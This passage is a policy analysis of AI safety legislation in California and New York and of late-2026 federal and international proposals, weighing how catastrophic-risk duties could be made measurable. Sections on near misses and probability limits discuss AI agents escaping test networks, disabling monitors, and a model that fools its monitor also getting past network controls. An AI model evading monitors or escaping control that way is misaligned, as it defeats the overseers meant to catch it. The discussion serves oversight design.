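The other is the definition of an incident, which included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the escape of model weights, and a critical failure of technical controls. Each counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, so OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of learning what had happened.

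The penalties differ by a similar margin. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $500 million in computing could have faced a penalty of $50 million for a first violation that caused harm and $150 million for a later one.

### The governor's reasons and the companies' reasons

In the veto message, Newsom objected mainly to how SB 1047 chose which models to regulate. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss small, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

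Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that threats could materialize quickly and called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble".

Newsom's point about small models is good, but it can't have been decisive, because he signed SB 53, which reaches fewer small developers than SB 1047 would have. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The expert panel's report had given him the evidence he asked for, which may have changed his mind. The more likely reason, though this is an inference, is that SB 53 required much less of developers. Anthropic praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year.

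The panel's advice doesn't account for the later cuts. SB 53 once included outside audits from 2030, which the committee says matched the panel's emphasis on independent evaluation, and legislators removed them. The other concessions to opponents that affected loss of control most were these:

- Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
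- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the bill covers.
- They made developers' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential.
- They dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, which leaves out the outside testers who are among the people most likely to see a model misbehave.

The committee doesn't record who asked for each change. The opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while the state Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

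Those last three groups made some reasonable arguments in a joint letter. They wrote that a developer shouldn't be responsible for a model that strangers have substantially modified, and that hackers or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries from the state's emergency office. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error, though the statute ties the amount to the severity of the violation. Their request for at least 60 days to correct violations was much weaker. If it had covered incident reports, a developer could have missed the 15-day deadline and then had two more months to file without penalty.

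The groups also complained that SB 53 left out small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build risky models. The final bill moved in the opposite direction. Industry therefore did not simply dictate the text, even though the committee attributes the higher revenue threshold to opposition in general.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators later change it through chapter amendments. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul proposed to replace the whole bill. Negotiations seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders won a somewhat stronger version than her first offer. She signed the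 bill "on the basis of this agreement", according to her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, though the bill's sponsors wanted stronger rules. The rewrite mostly adopted California's language. The governor also had a substantive reason for the changes, since one law for two large states is easier to follow.

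The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains the June text, which the New York State Legislature entirely repealed and replaced in the amended version.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Amended text, signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safeguards | Developer must implement appropriate ones | Developer describes in detail how it handles them |
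| Evading control | Plan must detail the tests for it | Plan covers risks from models that circumvent oversight during internal use |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Summaries in a public report |
| Incidents | Unrequested autonomous behavior, escaped weights or failed controls, if they show increased risk | California's four kinds |
| Cheap copies of frontier models | Covered if they cost over $5 million in computing | No separate coverage |
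| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, plus court orders | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The most surprising loss in the table is the coverage of distilled models. Developers can train these smaller models on a large model's output to give them similar abilities. The June text's clause on such models would have answered part of Newsom's complaint about small but dangerous systems, but the amended text omits it.

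The governor's version is stronger in a few respects. It lowered the number of casualties that count as a catastrophe from 100 to more than 50, added regular summaries of risks from internal use, and set up an office that can write rules. The June text had no yearly audit and no whistleblower section, so the amendment didn't remove them. The California committee credited the bill with whistleblower protections, but it was citing an earlier draft.

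In both states, negotiators removed bans on risky releases and requirements for early-warning reports but kept duties to publish. Bargaining can explain New York's changes, but measurability can't, because loss of control became no harder to measure between June and December 2025. The drafting record doesn't show how much of the bargaining was pressure and how much was persuasion.

Industry resistance isn't constant, however. CCIA, a technology association that fought SB 53, also opposed New York's chatbot bill, but Governor Hochul signed it with its prohibitions. Illinois enacted the yearly audits that California had dropped. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal goes beyond SB 53 by including audits and a mandatory federal evaluation before release, but the evaluators couldn't block a release and federal law would displace state law. Khan writes that Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days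 later, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. Competing companies have different interests in regulation, and a large developer may even welcome costs that a startup can't afford.

### Free speech and party politics

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Since the Supreme Court decided *Zauderer* in 1985, states have been fairly free to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Courts review requirements to express opinions on disputed subjects much more strictly. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that parts of two California laws probably violated the First Amendment. One made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, and the other made online services assess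 whether they might expose children to harmful content.

A duty to publish an opinion on whether a model might escape human control would be easier to challenge in court than a duty to publish the model's release date. Drafters of AI laws therefore have a reason to let developers describe their practices in their own words, as SB 53 does.

But SB 1047 turned out the opposite of what this concern would suggest. California's legislators dropped the duty to have a shutdown switch and kept the duty to publish a safety plan, even though requiring a switch raises fewer speech problems because it regulates what a company builds. New York has also forbidden chatbots to express personal opinions to minors, which restricts speech more directly than anything in the frontier laws. Legislators passed the ban despite the risk that courts could strike it down.

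Party conflict explains the treatment of bias better than it explains the treatment of other risks. Congressional Republicans and the Trump administration turned against disparate impact, and the main House draft of 2026 left discrimination out. Party conflict does not explain as well why loss of control has not become a federal duty. Three Republicans and three Democrats released the same draft, and Roll Call quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praising its bipartisanship and its focus on loss of control. He still opposed the bill because it would displace state laws. The dispute over displacing state laws divides people within both parties, and it has helped keep loss of control, which both parties take seriously, from becoming a federal duty.

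### Vagueness on purpose

Lawmakers can also have good reasons to avoid precise duties. A number that makes sense for today's models may be wrong in two years, and amending a statute can take that long. Newsom made this argument in 2024 when he called adaptability "critical", and the expert panel recommended that policymakers be able to change both the thresholds and the metrics behind them.

One way to tell deliberate flexibility from avoidance is to check whether the legislation gives someone the power to fill in the details later. SB 1047 would have done so by having a state agency update the bill's computing thresholds by regulation every year, with the board's approval. New York's amended law does so by giving its new office rulemaking power.

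The flexibility in SB 53 belongs mainly to the companies it regulates, which can revise their frameworks whenever they like. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and the legislature has to pass another bill to adopt them. The statute Newsom signed is therefore less adaptable in this respect than the bill he vetoed for being too rigid.

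Giving an agency more discretion also has a drawback. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable party, which in this field is usually a developer. The usual protection is to require the agency to publish proposed changes, take public comments and explain its decisions, but these steps slow the updates that the discretion was meant to allow.

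### Which explanations carry most weight for each risk

No study isolates the causes of these laws, so the weights below are inferences from the texts and their drafting histories.

The risk of bias led to concrete duties mainly because legislators already had a template, the impact ratio. That ratio is still as easy to calculate, so party conflict best explains why federal duties have weakened since 2025. Colorado's repeal had more to do with complaints about cost and uncertainty, and with a lawsuit.

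Privacy protection also depends mainly on older laws, such as the Illinois biometric act, which lets people sue. Visible victims help explain the 48-hour rule, since almost anyone can recognize the injury it covers from a single image.

The risk of unreliable AI seems to become a concrete duty through a combination of two factors, that it can be measured and that a regulator already exists, as in Utah's acne pilot. The AI Act probably leaves out numbers deliberately to allow flexibility, since it lets authorities challenge a provider's choices later.

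Whether a risk to human autonomy becomes a duty depends mostly on its victims, especially their age. Teenagers' deaths led to detailed rules on chatbots, despite objections from at least one industry group. Adults' dependence on chatbots rarely produces a comparable case, and there is no agreed measure of dependence.

The gaps in the rules on loss of control have two explanations. Nobody knows how to measure the probability that a model will escape, which is enough to explain why there is no numerical limit. Bargaining better explains why there is no shutdown duty or release ban, and why incident reports have an injury requirement. Legislators had written workable, if imperfect, provisions on shutdown, release and incident reports, but these disappeared after a veto or in negotiations. The companies' own safety plans then became the template for the remaining duties, which is probably why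 those duties resemble what the largest developers were already doing.

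## Could duties on catastrophic risk be made measurable, and should they be?

Legislators who wanted to require more than developers' own published plans could choose among at least five kinds of duty. From least to most demanding, a law could make developers report near misses, accept testers they did not choose, apply fixed safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, keep the probability of a catastrophe below a stated limit, or hold back a release until officials allow it. Inspectors could measure something under each duty, though not always what matters, and developers could game all five.

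### Near misses

A near-miss duty would cover the harmless escapes that the state laws mostly leave out, such as when an AI agent leaves its test network before an engineer stops it. The developer would count these escapes from its own logs, and an agency would check a sample.

The easiest way for a developer to game a count of near misses is to monitor less. Suppose one developer monitors 95% of its agents' actions and reports 19 near misses, while a rival monitors 10% and reports four. If the unmonitored actions resemble the monitored ones, the true figures are about 20 and 40, so the developer that reports fewer near misses is the more dangerous one. A reporting law would therefore also have to require developers to state how much they monitor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a similar measure of how well staff oversee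 the actions of AI agents, which outside evaluators would check.

Fines can also make the count less accurate, because a company fined for each report will define near misses narrowly. US aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI law could likewise punish companies for concealing near misses but not for the near misses themselves.

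### Testers the developer does not choose

Outside testers would measure what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure, for example whether it tries to disable its monitor. Under the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, the company hires its own auditor. An agency could instead assign testers from a licensed pool and pay them from fees collected from all developers.

There is good evidence from pollution control that auditors' independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

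A developer could still give testers too little time, or a version of the model without the tools its own engineers use. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, partly solve this. But the company can still control what the public learns. In a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of one evaluator's evidence. A regulator would need the unredacted version.

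The tests are also fragile. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording or format made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. A developer that knew the exact wording of a test could train its model to pass it, so testers would have to write new questions each time and keep them secret.

### Thresholds that trigger fixed safeguards

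Companies already use capability thresholds, but they choose both the threshold and what happens when a model reaches it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that at some companies reaching a threshold stops a release, while at others it requires more safeguards. Many companies leave out the safety margin called for in the EU's Code of Practice.

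A law could make duties on catastrophic risk measurable. For instance, it could require any model that completes 20% of a standard set of self-copying tasks to run only on machines with no route to the internet. Because testers may miss some of what a model can do, the law might lower that threshold to 10%. An inspector could check the network without knowing how likely the model is to escape. If the law also required an outsider to check the network before each hacking test, it would address the kind of configuration mistake behind Anthropic's four break-ins.

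A developer could game the threshold by making little effort to get its model to succeed and stopping at 9%. It could also exploit the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues describe companies that judge a new model by the risk it adds compared with a competitor's model or their own previous one. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth can be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, even though every company followed its rule. Measuring against a fixed baseline prevents this.

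Thresholds are also only a proxy for risk, because they measure what a model can do but not outside factors such as how well hospitals and banks can defend themselves.

### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

Nuclear and aviation regulators express their limits as levels of risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear rules, which treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

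Suppose a government decides to tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that some AI model causes a catastrophe, and five companies build frontier models. If their risks are independent, each can be allowed a fifth of the total, or 1 in 50,000 per year. If a sixth company enters the market, everyone's share has to fall to 1 in 60,000. By the 3/n rule for failure rates, a developer would have to operate for about 150,000 years without a catastrophe to show through its record alone that it stays within its 1 in 50,000 share.

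Testing is of limited use because the permitted risk per task is so small. If the developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, its share of the permitted risk is about one catastrophe in 180 trillion tasks. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 550 trillion simulated tasks without a catastrophe, which would cost $5.5 trillion at one cent per task.

Even that might prove little, because the agents all run copies of the same model. If the model behaves well until it gets access to, say, its own monitoring software, no number of tests without that access would show what it does afterwards.

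Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty, since nobody can run a reactor for 10,000 years to see whether it melts down. They break an accident into a chain of events and estimate each one. For an AI model, a developer might assume that:

- an agent tries to escape once a year;
- the monitoring system misses 1 attempt in 100;
- the network barrier then fails 1 time in 100;
- outside defenders then fail to contain the agent 1 time in 5.

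Multiplying these gives 1 in 50,000. A few hundred planted escape attempts could test the figure for the monitor, and a similar number could test the figure for the network barrier. But the multiplication works only if the two fail independently, and an agent that can fool the monitor may also know how to get past the network controls. If the network barrier fails half the time once the monitor has missed an attempt, the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, or fifty times the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control, so much of the estimate would rest on expert guesses. A developer that wanted a better result could change one guess from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and outsiders would struggle to refute it.

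A limit on the total risk would also be nearly impossible to enforce. A developer whose true risk was 1 in 500 would probably go decades without a catastrophe, and until one happened nobody could prove a breach. By contrast, a test could show at any time whether a company was meeting a rule that its monitor must catch at least 99 of every 100 planted attempts. Calculating the total is still useful, because the company has to state which barriers it relies on, and officials can then set limits for those barriers.

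### Power to delay or stop a release

If an agency can stop a release, compliance is easy to check, because a company either had permission on the day of release or it didn't. Deciding whether to give permission is harder, because the agency would still have to measure the risk. A company could also present a new model as an update to an old one, or use it internally for months without releasing it. Officials would face pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake and more technical staff than the agency.

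A fixed delay requires less judgment because it applies regardless of test results. This is one reason it became central to the debate at the end of 2026.

### Amodei's outline

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlines a federal law under which companies would assess the risks of each new model. The law would include embedded evaluators and mandatory outside testing by government agencies or organizations they license. The government could use a defined procedure to block the training, internal use or release of a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public".

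The most measurable proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people understanding or directing the work. An inspector could check compliance using records of which models did which research, without estimating the chance of a disaster. The weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", which determines when the wait applies. A company could release four small improvements instead of one large one and argue that none was significant.

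Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumption that the wait covers every improvement. Lifland supports the wait but wants it to be longer, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

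Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland expects decisions about blocking releases to be contested judgment calls, but would still rather have officials make them than leave companies to weigh their own risks and benefits.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own and will hold back each new frontier model for 14 days before using it to improve the next. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to the same report. Lifland estimates that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though that estimate is probably a little low.

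### OpenAI's yardstick

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The measure they suggest is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier.

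Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model assigns a probability to each fragment of a test text, given the fragments before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1) when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A perplexity of 2.7 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

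The measure has one clear advantage over counting computing operations, since it also picks up gains from more efficient training. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit:

- It misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Kaplan's figures, as the Rupture Brief relays them, put OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at the same loss of about 0.904 but at 127 and 142.5 on an index of capabilities.
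- It is easy to game. Each company measures it on its own private code, so their scores are not comparable, and a company could choose code that is harder to predict.
- It would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be a more dangerous path.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. He still considers the measure useful, mainly for following one company's models over time.

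An outside body could solve much of the comparison problem by testing every company's models on the same secret text and averaging over characters, since companies split text into fragments differently. This would not address reinforcement learning. Switching to an index of capabilities would also be an imperfect solution. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares one such index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

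OpenAI's proposal has a more basic gap. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to an Axios report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. In September, Sacks had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He prefers product liability to a system of approvals, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).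 Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival without them. OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, so it would also start with an advantage if perplexity became the standard.

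But some details don't fit. The waiting period would bind the companies with the strongest models and give the others time to catch up. It would also be more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A company looking for shelter would usually want protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws as well, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei arguing against both. Compliance with the law would not protect a company from liability, and states could go further than the federal rules in most areas.

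The charge is stronger against the choice of thresholds and tests, on which officials will need the companies' advice, than against having them at all.

### The Manchester Compact

The third proposal of 30 November came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good.

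| Question | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's limits | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Frontier AI companies | Companies that agree to join | Developers and governments, in general |
| What must they do? | Keep a much stronger model out of work on the next one | Show adequate safeguards before passing a limit | Keep AI under control, disclose risks, allow checks |
| What number, date or threshold applies? | 60 to 90 days at first | Perplexity, with no figure yet | None |
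| What evidence shows compliance? | Records of which models did the research | Each company's own score and its account of its safeguards | Not decided |
| What follows a breach? | Whatever Congress enacts | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

For now the compact is an aspiration. Burnham told the hearing that the four principles were "the start of a conversation", and the UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government can write concrete duties when it chooses to. The same announcement mentions a British cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines.

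Aspirations of this kind can lead to duties. In 1985 governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that set no limits on any chemical, and two years later in Montreal they agreed to cut named ones. They could measure those chemicals in tons, but human control over AI has no comparable unit. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the Institute's view that no reliable proof exists that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. A compact could still set a deadline for reporting incidents or give inspectors a right of access, since neither depends on such proof.

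### The case against early precision

A strong argument for lawmakers to wait is that companies work toward any number that has legal consequences. A limit on perplexity, for example, would reward a company for moving its effort into reinforcement learning. Official figures would then show a slowdown while models kept improving, and the public would be worse informed than with no limit.

Numerical thresholds also go out of date. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that the computing thresholds in AI laws were based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs produce better models, while companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that reasoning training probably improves ability more than pretraining does for the same amount of computing. Yet OpenAI's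 pretraining scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so a legislator who had rewritten the law in 2025 to ignore pretraining would have been wrong within about a year.

Disclosure avoids this problem because it lets officials learn before they decide. If five developers publish five different ways of monitoring their agents, a regulator can compare the results and later require the one that works best. A rule written today would probably copy the current practice of the most influential company and discourage the others from trying something better. Ziosi and colleagues raise a related worry about safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe to use. Because nobody can rule out unknown risks, a convincing safety case may create a false sense of safety.

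### What catastrophes change

All of this assumes that courts and officials can correct the law after a failure, and usually they can. Courts have worked out what discrimination means over thousands of cases, and American officials wrote their chemical safety rules after the Bhopal disaster. But if the first failure is large enough, or if people can't regain control afterwards, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson.

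Liability has the same limit, because it deters a company by threatening it with damages, and damages beyond what the company is worth have no further effect. A company worth $100 billion loses everything in a $100 billion disaster and has no more to lose in a $10 trillion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one.

Learning from disclosure also depends on developers reporting their failures, since officials can't find out which safeguards work if companies keep those failures private. California learned of OpenAI's alleged losses of control only through an investigation. A precise duty to report near misses makes the patient approach possible, so anyone who favors learning first has reason to support it.

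The two sides disagree less if one asks how much damage a wrong number would do. If a reporting deadline is three days and should have been five, some paperwork is hurried. If a waiting period is a month too long, a company loses a month of progress, which may matter in competition with China but is survivable. A wrong limit on the probability of catastrophe could stop a harmless model or certify a dangerous one, and nobody would know which had happened. Legislators can reasonably set exact rules now for reports, access for testers, network isolation and waiting periods, and leave limits on the models' abilities to an agency that can revise them.

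To keep such an agency revising its thresholds, a law could require it to review each one after two years and publicly renew or replace it, giving reasons. The old threshold should stay in force until the agency decides. Otherwise, a developer could escape a limit by delaying the review.
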